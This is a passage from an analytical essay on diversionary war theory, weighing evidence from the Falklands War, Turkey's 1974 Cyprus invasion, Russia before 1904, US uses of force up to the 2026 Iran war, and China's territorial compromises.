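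Argentina had also been losing a separate dispute with Chile over islands in the Beagle Channel. The Committee of Privy Counsellors thought this made the junta more likely to seek a success in the Falklands to make up for it. Britain meanwhile planned to withdraw HMS *Endurance*, its only regular naval vessel in the area, and Argentines took this as a sign that Britain was losing interest in the Falklands.

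Then a scrap-metal merchant, Constantino Davidoff, sent workmen to South Georgia on an Argentine naval transport ship. They landed without the required British permission and raised the Argentine flag. Britain sent *Endurance* with marines to remove them. The local British governor suspected that the Argentine navy was using Davidoff as a front, but British intelligence judged that the government in Buenos Aires had not arranged the landing.

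Argentina originally planned to invade the Falklands no earlier than 15 May. Waiting would have helped it, because the southern winter would have made a British counterattack harder and Britain was about to reduce its fleet. Trouble at home might explain why the government invaded early anyway, but the officers testified that they hurried because they expected the South Georgia incident to bring more British ships to the area. On 31 March the British press reported that a nuclear-powered submarine was on its way.

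### A bargain between officers

Schenoni and colleagues give two more reasons to doubt that the junta wanted a distraction. One is that the junta made no plans for propaganda. The economy minister learned of the landing on the morning it happened, and the head of intelligence learned the night before. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the junta was planning a surprise attack and had told only about ten people by January. It also hardly needed a campaign to persuade Argentines that the islands were theirs.

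The other reason is that the junta had already been willing to risk a war when it was popular. In December 1978, a few months after Argentina won the football World Cup, it sent its fleet to seize the Beagle Channel islands from Chile. A storm delayed the attack, and the Pope then offered to mediate.

Some evidence from 1978 supports the diversionary explanation. The navy formally proposed seizing the Falklands that year, and the army and air force members of the junta voted against it. They accepted a similar plan after the economy had deteriorated. Diversion would explain the change, but so would three more years of failed negotiations, and in 1978 the junta was already facing a possible war with Chile.

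The best evidence of a domestic motive is a bargain that Schenoni and colleagues mention in arguing against diversion. According to recent historical work, Galtieri accepted the navy's plan to invade the Falklands in return for its support for his presidency. If so, he agreed to the war at least partly to gain office, which fits Levy and Vakili's definition of diversion but not the usual story about distracting an angry public. The bargain does not explain why the navy wanted the islands so much, which had more to do with nationalism and the long dispute with Britain.

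Schenoni and colleagues instead explain the invasion using prospect theory, the psychological theory that people take bigger risks to recover a loss than to make a gain. Argentina fell from the world's eighth-largest economy in 1960 to its 22nd-largest in 1980, and many of its officers saw the Falklands as stolen territory. The junta was small and secretive, so it had nobody to challenge this way of thinking. The theory resembles gambling for resurrection, except that the leaders are trying to recover their country's losses rather than save their own jobs. It is better at explaining why the junta cared about the islands than why it invaded in 1982, since Argentina had been declining for decades.

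### Repression, reform or war

Political scientist Amy Oakes argues that researchers should ask what else a troubled government could have done. *Diversionary War and Argentina's Invasion of the Falkland Islands* (2006) criticizes studies that relate unrest directly to the use of force and ignore what makes one response more likely than another. Oakes thinks leaders turn to war when they lack the means to repress protests or make reforms.

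Her later book, reviewed in Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Diversionary War*, also distinguishes small displays of force from wars. Rich and poor governments are equally likely to stage the displays, but poor ones are more likely to start wars. This could help explain why statistical studies that count every threat as a dispute find so little evidence of diversion.

Schenoni and colleagues object that the junta was able to repress its opponents. It had crushed an armed guerrilla movement in the late 1970s, and its forces broke up the demonstration on 30 March. But breaking up one march is much easier than governing for years through an economic crisis, which repression cannot fix. Planning also started before the large protests, which is a more serious problem for Oakes's account.

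In *The Origins of the South Atlantic War* (2001), Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen similarly object that Argentine society was too "demobilised" to force the junta into a diversionary war. The protest on 30 March suggests that this was becoming less true, although the junta might not have known this when it began planning.

In *Diversionary War*, Oakes (2012) concludes that diversion is at best an ineffectual way to deal with unrest. But governments that choose war may already be in worse trouble than those that choose reform, so their later collapse does not prove that war was the worse option.

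### Staying to fight

After the landing, the junta could still have used the weeks before Britain's fleet arrived to negotiate a withdrawal. Schenoni and colleagues count at least four proposals that it rejected, each better for Argentina than defeat. On 10 April, as the American secretary of state arrived with one of them, Galtieri told a crowd from the presidential balcony that Argentina would fight if the British came.

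Gambling for resurrection explains this decision better than it explains the invasion. Before April the junta could have kept negotiating without much political risk. Once it had taken the islands and crowds had celebrated, giving them back would have been a humiliation that Galtieri might not have survived. Like Germany's leaders in the First World War, the junta had made its hold on power depend on a result it was unlikely to get.

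Whether the invasion was a gamble depends on what the junta expected. Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen say the junta assumed Britain probably would not try to retake the islands. But at least six Argentine intelligence reports between 1979 and 1981 had warned of a sizeable British response. Anaya testified that Argentina could never win a war against Britain, but also that it could do more damage to the British fleet than Britain could bear. A leader who believed the second claim could have hoped that Britain would give up.

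Argentine forces surrendered on 14 June. Galtieri lost the presidency within days, the military gave up power the following year, and a court later sent him to prison for mishandling the war.

### The war in British politics

Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government was also unpopular before the war and won the next election easily, but it had not sought a conflict. In February 1982 the defence secretary refused to reverse the decision to withdraw *Endurance*, and the Cabinet did not discuss the Falklands that year until 25 March. Once Argentina had invaded, Thatcher may have had a political reason to send the fleet, because accepting the loss of the islands could have ended her premiership. But a secure prime minister would also have been under great pressure to respond.

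Researchers disagree about how much the Falklands victory helped Thatcher. In 1987 David Sanders and colleagues argued that the Conservatives were already recovering before the invasion because voters had become more hopeful about their own finances, and that the war added little. Helmut Norpoth found a substantially larger effect the same year. The question is hard to settle because the economy and the war improved the government's position at about the same time. In either case, a leader planning a diversion could learn little from Thatcher's success, because Argentina attacked first and Britain won.

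### Turkey and Cyprus in 1974

Cyprus had a Greek majority and a Turkish minority. Before the island became independent in 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey agreed to treaties guaranteeing its constitution. On 15 July 1974 the military government in Greece backed a coup in Cyprus that installed Nikos Sampson, a Greek nationalist, as president. Turkey invaded five days later.

The Turkish government had domestic reasons to want a success. No party had won a majority in the 1973 election, and Prime Minister Bülent Ecevit's secular party took months to negotiate a coalition with a religious one. *Huzursuz Bir Ortaklığın Ses Getiren*, a study of that government, describes how the government invoked the treaties to act alone.

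However, the date of the coup explains the timing of the invasion much better than anything in Turkish politics does, and Ecevit had no control over that date. The coup also put Turkish Cypriots in real danger. According to a document collection from the National Security Archive, Turkey's leaders were concerned for their safety and needed no encouragement to invade.

Turkey first asked Britain to join it in restoring Cyprus's previous government, and the two countries held talks in London on 17 July, according to Kazamias's *The 1974 Coup and the Turkish Invasion*. A leader who wanted a military triumph for himself would have had less reason to share it. Kazamias nonetheless calls the coup an ideal pretext for an invasion that Turkey had long planned. This is a reason to doubt that Turkey wanted only to protect the constitution, but it is not evidence that Ecevit wanted to distract voters,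 because Turkey could have planned the invasion for strategic reasons.

Turkey had threatened to invade Cyprus in 1964 and 1967, before it intervened in 1974. Its government had a parliamentary majority in 1967, so that threat did not depend on a weak coalition. A more secure government would therefore probably have intervened in 1974 too.

Diversion is a little more plausible for Turkey's second offensive, in August. Sampson had lost power on 23 July, peace talks had begun in Geneva, and the first landing had made Ecevit very popular. But Turkey still held only a small part of the island and wanted a separate Turkish zone, which gave it a strategic reason to continue.

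The war did not keep Ecevit in office. His coalition quarrelled over what to do with the captured territory, and he resigned in September, hoping an early election would turn his popularity into a majority. The other parties refused to hold one, and his opponents formed a government the next year. A leader who depends on coalition partners can therefore lose office even after a successful and popular war.

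### Russia before its war with Japan

The most famous evidence for a diversionary war is a remark attributed to Vyacheslav Plehve, Russia's interior minister. As strikes and peasant unrest spread before the 1904 war with Japan, Plehve supposedly said that Russia needed a "short victorious war" to hold back revolution.

The remark comes from the memoirs of Sergei Witte, who had lost his post as finance minister in 1903 and was a bitter rival of Plehve. Witte wanted to show that others were to blame for the war. Plehve could not dispute the story, because a revolutionary had killed him in July 1904, long before the memoirs appeared. Plehve may have said it, but Witte's account is not reliable enough to prove it.

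Even if the remark is genuine, it shows only what one minister hoped a war would do. Tsar Nicholas II made the final decisions on foreign policy. Russia and Japan had been negotiating over Manchuria, which Russian troops occupied, and Korea, which Japan wanted to control. Russia replied slowly and would not accept Japan's terms. In February 1904 Japan broke off the talks and struck first, attacking the Russian fleet at Port Arthur.

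If Russian leaders caused the war for domestic reasons, they must have done so by deliberately provoking Japan. Their preparations make this unlikely, since the Trans-Siberian Railway, which had to carry their troops and supplies, still had a gap at Lake Baikal. Nicholas did not think Japan would dare to attack. Some of his ministers may have wanted a diplomatic victory to impress the public, but Russian ambitions in Asia and contempt for Japanese strength can explain the refusal to compromise.

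News of defeats in the war with Japan added to the unrest that became the revolution of 1905, and Nicholas had to promise an elected parliament. He kept his throne until 1917 partly because he made peace in 1905 and still had enough loyal troops to suppress the revolution.

### Hidden motives and famous cases

Leaders seldom admit that they started a war to stay in power, so the lack of an admission in the records is only weak evidence against diversion. An accusation from a rival such as Witte is also weak evidence that a war was diversionary.

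Schenoni and colleagues suggest that the diversionary account of the Falklands became popular partly because the landing came so soon after a big demonstration. People tend to look for the cause of an event in whatever happened just before it. If researchers then choose the Falklands as an easy case for the theory because of that timing, it may be a harder case than they assume. Fravel's negative result is still important because the theory's supporters had relied heavily on that war, but two cases cannot show that diversion never happens.

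Historians who start with wars will find domestic trouble before many of them simply because such trouble is common. A fair test would also include governments that faced riots, had a plan and a suitable enemy, and stayed at peace. The Argentine junta of 1978 and the Turkish government of 1967 are useful for this reason, but few books have been written about such cases.

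## The United States: uses of force since 1945 and the 2026 war with Iran

The United States has used force abroad so often since 1945 that researchers can study it without comparing its recessions and elections with those of very different countries. They disagree about whether trouble at home makes presidents more likely to use force, and much of the disagreement comes from how they count the times a president could have used force but didn't.

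### Trouble at home and the decision to use force

Many of these studies start from a list that Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan compiled for their book *Force Without War*. It records occasions when the United States used its armed forces to influence events abroad without going to war. Ostrom and Job (1986), in *The President and the Political Use of Force*, used the list to estimate how likely a president was to use force at any given time. They assumed that presidents cannot weigh every consideration and so follow a simple rule based on a few conditions abroad, a few at home and a few in their own situation. All three kinds helped predict the use of force.

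In *The Influence of Domestic and International Politics*, James and Oneal (1991) concluded that domestic politics influenced the decision to use force more than the international situation did. They considered this a serious challenge to realism, which explains foreign policy mainly by a country's position among other states.

This isn't necessarily evidence of diversion. Domestic politics would also influence the decision if popular presidents felt freer to use force, which is the opposite of what diversionary theory predicts.

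In *Domestic Discontent and the External Use of Force*, Morgan and Bickers (1992) argued that it also matters who is unhappy. A leader can ignore critics who were never going to offer support, but must keep the support of the groups that hold the government in power. They expected diversion to involve actions short of war. They compared American uses of force between 1953 and 1976 with the president's support within his own party, and the results strongly supported their version of the theory.

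The type of economic trouble may matter too. Fordham's *Partisanship, macroeconomic policy, and U.S. uses of force, 1949-1994* (1998) found that Republican presidents were more likely than Democrats to use force when unemployment was high. Republicans are more reluctant to risk inflation to reduce unemployment, so they have fewer ways to deal with it at home.

### Counting the chances to use force

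Studies that count how often presidents used force in each month or year have a basic problem: presidents usually need a crisis to respond to, so the counts depend partly on how many crises occur. Suppose ten crises occur during years of high unemployment and five during an equal number of years of low unemployment. If presidents use force in 40% of crises regardless of the economy, they will use it four times in the bad years and twice in the good ones. Unemployment will seem to double the use of force, even though it did not affect how presidents responded to crises.

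Meernik and Waterman therefore studied crises instead of periods of time in *The Myth of the Diversionary Use of Force by American Presidents* (1996). They also thought earlier researchers were wrong to assume that force brings presidents a large political reward. They found little evidence that presidential popularity, support in Congress, the economy or elections affected the use of force between 1953 and 1988.

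This method requires a list of crises that includes those in which the president did nothing as well as those in which the president acted. Meernik (1991), in *Presidential Decision Making and the Political Use of Military Force*, compiled 412 international crises in which the president could reasonably be assumed to have considered force. Meernik (2000), in *Modeling International Crises and the Political Use of Military Force by the USA*, then modelled both when such crises occur and what presidents do in them. The results suggested that researchers who did not model when crises occur may have mistaken a run of crises for diversion.

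Another problem is that researchers often find crises by searching newspapers. Foster and Warren (2016) point out in *Testing electoral theories of US military deployment* that foreign news competes for space with the economy and scandals. During a recession, a newspaper might leave out some foreign crises it would otherwise have covered. The president would then seem to have had fewer chances to use force, and so to have used it in an unusually large share of them.

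A more basic objection to starting with crises is that a president who wants a distraction could create a crisis by making demands that the other country is sure to reject. Researchers who treat crises as outside the president's control will miss this kind of diversion. Meernik and Waterman therefore also tested whether domestic conditions led to crises, and again found little evidence of a link.

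The results for elections are similar over a longer period. Gowa (1998), in *Politics at the Water's Edge*, found that between 1870 and 1992 neither the party in power nor the electoral calendar affected how often the United States used force. Only changes in the country's power and the outbreak of general wars did. Fordham (2002), in *Another Look at “Parties, Voters, and the Use of Force Abroad”*, repeated the analysis with better data and newer statistical methods. He agreed with Gowa about parties and elections but concluded that she had underestimated the economy's effect.

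The agreement about elections fits poorly with the idea that presidents want a rally in public support before people vote. The disagreement about the economy is harder to resolve, because the economy can affect whether a country goes to war, but a coming war can also affect the economy. Foster and Warren tried to avoid this problem by looking for economic trouble unrelated to war. They used changes in interest rates that the Federal Reserve's forecasts could not explain, and tracked what happened in the four years after each change.

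Harmful changes in interest rates had no significant effect on the use of force. There was weak evidence that presidents issued fewer executive orders on foreign policy afterwards, whereas presidents trying to turn attention abroad would issue more. But approval ratings did not clearly fall until 39 months after the change, so the presidents may never have been in enough trouble to want a diversion. Foster and Warren also warn that their data might be too limited to detect an effect.

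Individual cases can be just as hard to interpret. In August 1998 President Bill Clinton ordered missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan, three days after admitting to an improper relationship with Monica Lewinsky. Many people suspected that he was trying to divert attention from the scandal. Foster and Warren cite a case study by Hendrickson that finds this explanation implausible. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa less than two weeks before the strikes, so those attacks also explain the timing.

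### A hostile Congress

William Howell and Jon Pevehouse (2005) studied how often presidents used force in each quarter between 1945 and 2000, separating major operations from minor ones. Presidents used major force more often when their party was strong in Congress, but party strength made no difference to minor uses of force.

Congress rarely passes a law that stops a president from using force. But its members can hold hearings, threaten to withhold money and criticize the president on television, and a president who expects this may decide against a large operation. According to Foster and Warren, Kriner (2010) argues that the opposition in Congress can also shorten military operations by using media attention to turn the public against them.

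An unpopular president may therefore have a stronger motive to start a war but be less able to start one. An unpopular president's party often loses seats in the midterm elections, and the new Congress then makes a major war politically riskier. If motive and ability usually change in opposite directions, a study could find no link between a president's troubles and the use of force even if some presidents wanted a diversion.

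The main evidence on the other side is Brulé (2006), *Congressional Opposition, the Economy, and U.S. Dispute Initiation, 1946-2000*. When the economy was in decline, presidents were more likely to start a militarized interstate dispute if the opposition controlled Congress than if their own party did. Brulé argues that an opposition Congress prevents the president from doing much about the economy. The president then looks for a way to show leadership without Congress's approval, and using force abroad is one of the few options.

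Both findings could be right, because militarized disputes include threats and brief clashes as well as wars. A hostile Congress might discourage a president from invading but make a quick air strike or show of naval force more attractive. That would produce more disputes in Brulé's data and fewer major operations in Howell and Pevehouse's.

Howell and Pevehouse's result could also come from the kind of president who wins large majorities, since a bold politician might be both good at winning elections and quick to use force. Foster and Warren tested this by comparing elections between 1870 and 1994 that narrowly gave one party the presidency and both houses of Congress with elections that narrowly failed to. Luck plays a large part in such close results, so the presidents in the two groups should be similar on average.

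They found no significant difference in the use of force. In two of their estimates, presidents whose party controlled both houses used force about a quarter more often, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Their list also does not separate major uses of force from minor ones. If Congress restrains only major operations, the more numerous minor ones could have hidden the effect. Howell and Pevehouse's finding remains plausible, but the evidence that Congress causes the difference is weaker than the evidence for the correlation.

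### The attack on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel launched a full-scale air attack on Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American aircraft had bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and American forces had captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. President Donald Trump's Republican Party controlled both houses of Congress during all three operations. The war therefore fits Howell and Pevehouse's finding that presidents order major uses of force more often when their party is strong in Congress.

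Trump was unpopular when the war began, but not unusually so for his second term. The table shows his average approval rating, mostly from the *New York Times* tracker that *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) uses in its review of American polls.

| Time | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Inauguration, January 2025 | 50% |
| The months after the June 2025 strikes on Iran | about 44% |
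| Just before the attack of 28 February 2026 | 41% |
| 7 April 2026, when Trump agreed to a ceasefire | 39% |
| Mid-August 2026 | about 36% |

His party also faced midterm elections in November. Polling averages at the end of February, which James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations cited in *Trump Says He’s Not Watching the Clock on Iran* (2026), showed Democrats leading by 5.5 points on which party people would support for Congress. In the same averages, disapproval of Trump's handling of the economy exceeded approval by 18 points, and the gap on inflation was 28 points.

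The administration said it went to war partly to prevent Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Ramsay and Gallagher note that this clashed with the administration's earlier claim that the June 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Trump still gave this reason in August 2026, when he told a crowd that it justified paying slightly more for petrol (Waldman 2026, *How Trump misunderstood what Americans think about war*).

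The killing of so many of Iran's leaders suggests that the administration also hoped to bring down or disable the Iranian government. Many Americans were unsure what the war was for. In one poll a week after it began, 62% said the administration had not clearly explained its reasons. In April, 57% said they did not understand Trump's objectives well.

### A war without a rally

Ramsay and Gallagher reviewed polls from the first two months of the war, when a rally was most likely. Trump's average approval fell two points between the attack and 7 April. Support for the war itself approached or reached 50% in some of the earliest polls and fell after the first week. No poll showed majority support for the war.

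Some of the apparent fall in support comes from differences between pollsters and the questions they asked. Fox News found 50% approval of "the current U.S. military action" in the first days of the war, while YouGov found 35% support for "attacks on Iran" in mid-March. Americans were less supportive when a question used the word "war".

Polls by the same organization are easier to compare. Approval in Ipsos polls fell from 38% in mid-March to 35% at the end of the month. Support in YouGov polls fell from 34% to 31% over two weeks in April. So support for the war fell, but probably by less than the gap between the highest early poll and the lowest later one.

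Ramsay and Gallagher warn that nobody can neatly isolate the war's effect on Trump's approval. Over the same period, the administration did two other unpopular things: it imposed large tariffs and used lethal violence against American citizens protesting its immigration policy. If these would have reduced Trump's approval by four points without a war, a fall of two points would mean that the war had helped him slightly. The level of public support for the war is better evidence that there was no large rally, because those poll questions were about Iran.

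Fear of Iran was not enough to produce a rally. In the first days of the war, 61% of Americans agreed that Iran was a real threat to national security. A week later, 59% said Iran had not posed an imminent military threat. At the start, only 27% thought the United States had tried hard enough to reach a diplomatic solution. Many people could therefore dislike and fear the Iranian government and still think the attack was unnecessary.

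Democrats and Republicans were sharply divided over the war, as in the poll that Cassier reports. Most independents also opposed it, with 66% against it by late April. Democratic politicians mostly argued that Trump should have asked Congress for permission, rather than proposing a different Iran policy of their own. This argument still gave Democratic voters an early reason to oppose him, and in one March poll 59% of voters overall agreed that he should have asked Congress.

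Petrol prices rose after Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the passage through which much of the world's oil leaves the Persian Gulf. Higher prices made the war more unpopular, but Ramsay and Gallagher think they explain only part of the opposition. Most Americans expected a long war from the beginning and doubted that Trump had a clear plan.

### Was the war a diversion?

The circumstances look like those of a diversionary war. Trump was losing support, his party was likely to lose seats, and the public had just seen a quick success in Venezuela. No obvious emergency in Iran forced him to act in February. He might have hoped that another quick victory would make voters think better of him and pay less attention to prices.

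But the timing was poor for a leader who wanted a rally to affect an election. The midterms were eight months away, and George H. W. Bush's much larger rally during the Gulf War had mostly disappeared within eight months.

Trump also had recent evidence that bombing Iran would not make him popular. His approval stopped falling for a few months after the June 2025 strikes but did not recover, and it started falling again in the autumn. Even after the capture of Maduro, his average approval at the end of February was lower than the previous summer. He may have ignored these figures or expected a bigger victory to have a bigger effect, but they make a rally a less obvious motive.

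The administration also did not prepare the public for the war. Like the Argentine junta's lack of propaganda, this is only weak evidence against diversion, because the attack depended on surprise.

Trump's domestic troubles also don't match the ones that researchers have linked to American uses of force. Morgan and Bickers found that presidents used force more often when they lost support within their own party. In February only 32% of white voters without a college degree, the core of Trump's support, disapproved of him, and the figure reached 54% by late May, after three months of war. Fordham's study suggests that Republican presidents are more inclined to use force when unemployment is high, but the public's main complaint about Trump was high prices, which a war that threatened the oil supply was likely to push up further.

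The strongest evidence against diversion is the attack of June 2025. The same president bombed Iran over its nuclear programme when he had been in office for only five months and the midterms were more than a year away, so his willingness to do so did not come from the election campaign. The 2026 attack was larger. Domestic pressure could explain that, but so could the failure of the earlier strikes to settle the nuclear question, Israel's wishes, or overconfidence after two short operations.

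A preventive motive explains the choice of Iran better than a search for votes does. The administration said it wanted to stop a hostile government from getting nuclear weapons, and a politically secure president could have had the same aim. Trump's unpopularity therefore isn't needed to explain the attack, although the stated reason may not have been the whole reason, and a preventive motive doesn't show that the war was wise.

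Trump's own statements are weak evidence of whether politics influenced his decisions about the war. In May he told his cabinet, "I don't care about the midterms." Lindsay thinks this may have been sincere, partly because Trump kept refusing to talk about the cost of living, the issue voters cared about most. But presidents routinely deny that politics influences their decisions about war. Trump also had a particular reason to deny it, since Iran would have held out for better terms if it thought he needed a deal before November.

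On the available evidence, the war was probably not diversionary in the strict sense, because Trump would likely have gone to war even if he had been more secure. Domestic politics could still have influenced its timing or size. Historians may have to wait many years for the private records that could settle the question.

### From the ceasefire to the midterms

On 7 April Trump agreed to a two-week ceasefire on condition that Iran reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Two-thirds of Americans approved of the ceasefire. Six days later he imposed a naval blockade on Iran, and Iran went back on its promise to reopen the strait. The two sides repeatedly extended the ceasefire but never reached a settlement.

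In June only one in four Americans thought the war had been worth its costs, according to Reuters' *Few in US say Iran war was worth it* (2026). Both sides increased their attacks in July, several Americans died, and Trump's approval began to fall again. By August two major diplomatic efforts had paused the fighting but produced no lasting agreement, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026) reports that the war was using up American military supplies and had not resolved the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme.

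These events allow a partial test of gambling for resurrection. A leader desperate to turn a failing war into a victory might have sent ground troops into Iran, even though about two-thirds of Americans opposed doing so. Trump instead relied on a blockade, occasional strikes and negotiations, which carried less risk than an invasion and left him able to settle later.

He did not accept a disappointing settlement either, which fits Downs and Rocke's point that leaders delay admitting failure. But bargaining offers a simpler explanation for much of the delay. If both sides expect better terms later, neither will hurry to compromise. Trump insisted that waiting favored America because the blockade was hurting Iran's economy. Iran's leaders had reason to think that waiting favored them, because high oil prices were hurting Trump's party.

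Trump's approval stood at 32% in a Reuters/Ipsos poll on the eve of the election, just above a record low of 31% two weeks earlier, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump approval rating at 32%, nears low of 31%*. Democrats then won control of Congress. Vice-President JD Vance blamed the war for the defeat, while Trump said he would "do it again". In a poll of voters, 34% called the war "crucial" to their vote, according to ABC News' *Vance blames Iran war for Republicans' midterms defeat* (2026).

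Vance was probably right that the war hurt Republicans, but it was not the only cause of their defeat. The president's party has gained seats in the House of Representatives in only four of 41 midterm elections since the 1860s, and Republicans began 2026 with a very small majority. Democrats led before the war, and their lead had grown by only 1.6 points by late May. People who called the war crucial may have decided how to vote before it started.

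Exit polls suggested that voters were reacting to the economy. According to CBS News (2026), the issues that had helped Trump win in 2024 hurt his party two years later. The war and the economy aren't fully separate explanations, because the closure of the strait raised petrol prices. Lindsay thought voters who left Trump were reacting more to the war's effect on the economy than to the war itself.

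Trump's position weakened further after the election. In a poll from 9 to 11 November, 32% of Americans approved of him and 63% disapproved, his worst result in that series. In other recent polls, his approval was between 30% and 32% (Stevenson, 2026, *Trump's approval rating keeps falling after midterm losses*).

He did not escalate the war in response. On 8 November he said new American attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in negotiations (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026). Ten days later the talks had stalled and the blockade continued (Outlook India, *Iran War Stalemate*, 2026).

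By 4 December Iran was insisting on seven conditions for reopening the strait. Trump argued that the blockade was working so well that the United States needed neither a deal nor a return to full-scale fighting. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that American forces were still destroying Iranian drones that laid mines, and that Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its own strikes. Trump did not seem to be gambling everything on a late victory, though a month without a major American attack is too short to prove much.

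### What a weakened president could gain from force

Trump cannot run for president again, so a rally could not win him another term. It could improve his standing with Congress or help Republican candidates in 2028, but small rallies rarely last that long. Baker and Oneal thought a president could gain five points in the best circumstances, which would raise a 32% rating only to 37%. An air strike also gives voters no obvious reason to worry less about food prices or about losing their jobs to AI.

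A president can also use foreign policy to get attention without fighting. In *Diversionary temptations*, Burbach compared the political benefits of force with those of other dramatic acts of foreign policy. He found that the gains from force were modest, that other acts could bring similar gains, and that force helped less in many of the situations where a president most needed support. A settlement with Iran that reopened the strait would also deal with one cause of high prices, while another war would not.

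Gambling for resurrection also fits Trump's situation poorly. His term ends in January 2029 whether he wins a war or not. The new House of Representatives could impeach him with a simple majority, but removing him would take two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 loyal senators could keep him in office. His hold on office depends mainly on Republican politicians and the voters who choose them. Most Republicans supported the war with Iran in the spring, but Trump has since lost support among some of his core supporters. Another unpopular war could weaken the Republican support that protects him from removal.

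His place in history is still at stake. A president who expects to be remembered for a failed war might gamble on a spectacular success elsewhere, because another failure would do his reputation little further harm. This is the logic of gambling for resurrection, with reputation in place of office. None of the statistical studies of American uses of force tests for this motive, and reputation is hard to measure. The motive may influence some presidents, but there is no good evidence of how strong it is.

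Trump doesn't face another election, which also removes a restraint on him. The studies of term limits suggest that losing this restraint matters more on average than losing a motive to divert attention. He can still hurt his party, but he has said he doesn't care about the midterms, and he kept up the blockade through the campaign.

The new Congress may replace some of that restraint. From January 2027 Democrats will be able to hold hearings on the war and refuse requests for more money. Ramsay and Gallagher add that the public did not give the administration even the initial benefit of the doubt it often gave in earlier wars, and that this makes it politically dangerous to ask for sacrifices in a new war.

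If Howell and Pevehouse are right, these conditions make another major war less likely. If Brulé is also right, the same conditions could make small operations more tempting, since Trump will find it hard to pass laws and may look for something he can do alone. Hearings and budget fights take months, so they do much less to restrain an operation like the capture of Maduro, which can be over before Congress votes. But a president can misjudge how long an operation will last. Trump told Americans that the war with Iran would be short, and nine months later the United States was still blockading Iranian ports.

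## China: domestic trouble and the use of force since 1949

Since the Communist Party took power in 1949, China's leaders have faced famine, rebellion and mass protest. These crises usually made them more willing to compromise with neighbouring countries. Fravel's 2005 article *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* counts 23 territorial disputes between China and other governments since 1949. China had settled 17 of them, usually by accepting less than half of the disputed land.

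China also offered substantial compromises in 17 disputes, though not the same 17 that it settled. It recovered Hong Kong and Macao without giving up any territory, while its offers to India and Bhutan had not produced a settlement by 2005. It offered a compromise in all 16 land border disputes, but in only one of four island disputes and never over Taiwan.

### Concessions in hard times

The theory of diversionary peace holds that unrest at home can give a government reason to compromise with its neighbours. A government can often leave a border dispute unresolved for decades with little harm. A rebellion near the border makes the dispute more dangerous, because the neighbour could arm or shelter the rebels. The government may then give up land if the neighbour will close the border, hand over rebel leaders or let the government's troops chase rebels across it. Unrest far from the border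 can have a similar effect, since better relations with neighbours bring trade and free soldiers and money for use at home.

China was especially exposed to this problem. Ethnic minorities such as Tibetans and Mongols lived across about 60% of its territory, mostly near the land borders, and the new government had little control there.

China's 1960 settlement with Burma shows how the exchange worked. The two countries held talks in 1956 after their border patrols clashed, but China would not accept Burma's demands about four disputed areas. Then Tibetans revolted against Chinese rule. By early 1959 perhaps more than 50,000 rebels controlled most of Tibet outside two main towns and the highways. In August Chinese soldiers pursuing rebels south ran into Indian troops and fought them.

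Two weeks later the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, agreed to seek a settlement with India. Premier Zhou Enlai wrote to Burma's prime minister, Ne Win, to reopen talks, and the two signed a preliminary agreement in January 1960. China accepted many of the demands it had refused three years earlier. It received only 18% of the disputed land, about 340 square kilometres, while Burma received a strategic road, a salt mine and the northern boundary it preferred. In return China got a quieter border and permission for limited operations in Burma against Chinese Nationalist troops who had fled there. It also hoped the agreement would encourage India to compromise.

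Fravel finds the same pattern in four periods of trouble. The second followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's disastrous campaign to transform farming and industry.

| Trouble at home | Countries offered a compromise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt in Tibet, 1959 | Burma, Nepal, India | China received 18% of the disputed land from Burma and 6% from Nepal; talks with India failed |
| Famine and unrest in Xinjiang, 1962 | North Korea, Mongolia, Pakistan, Afghanistan, Soviet Union | Settlements with all except the Soviet Union |
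| Tiananmen protests, 1989 | Soviet Union, Laos, Vietnam | Roughly equal division of the disputed areas |
| Separatist violence in Xinjiang, 1990s | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan | China received about 22%, 32% and, in Tajikistan's Pamir mountains, 4% |

Another explanation is that China was trying to win friends against a stronger rival. Fravel replies that China made its offers in early 1960, while its relations with the Soviet Union were still cordial. The Central Asian settlements are better evidence against that explanation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, China could have pressed three weak new countries for the 34,000 square kilometres it claimed from them, but it accepted much less. Kazakhstan sent suspected separatists back to China and closed newspapers.

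Some cases don't fit Fravel's theory. China offered three compromises, in 1956, 1957 and 2004, when the regime faced no threat. It also offered none during the worst years of the Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1969, when Mao encouraged young radicals to attack the party's own officials. Fravel argues that China's leaders had created this chaos deliberately and that the foreign ministry had largely stopped working. Both points are reasonable, but the theory would be more convincing without an exception for one of the worst crises in the country's modern history.

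The theory also applies only where a neighbour has something useful to offer and China's leaders can give up the land without too much political harm. The party has promised to unify Taiwan with the mainland, so a concession there could damage its legitimacy when it most needed support. Another country's help with uninhabited islands would do almost nothing to make the regime safer. The record of compromise on land is therefore a poor guide to what China would do about Taiwan.

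### Counting all of China's disputes

China looks less peaceful in a count of every militarized interstate dispute. According to Johnston's *China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992* (1998), the United States was the only major power more prone to disputes than China before the 1990s. China's disputes were also more hostile than average. Johnston warns that this does not make China the second most aggressive power, because the count includes disputes that other countries started.

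Johnston also tested the diversionary theory by comparing trouble at home with China's dispute behaviour a year later. The measures of trouble accounted for almost 30% of the variation in that behaviour, but the protest data ended in 1982 and so missed Tiananmen.

A statistical relationship between domestic trouble and the use of force, whether positive or negative, cannot show leaders' motives, because foreign governments may also exploit or avoid a country in trouble. Researchers have to look at individual crises to separate these possibilities.

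### Deterrence instead of diversion

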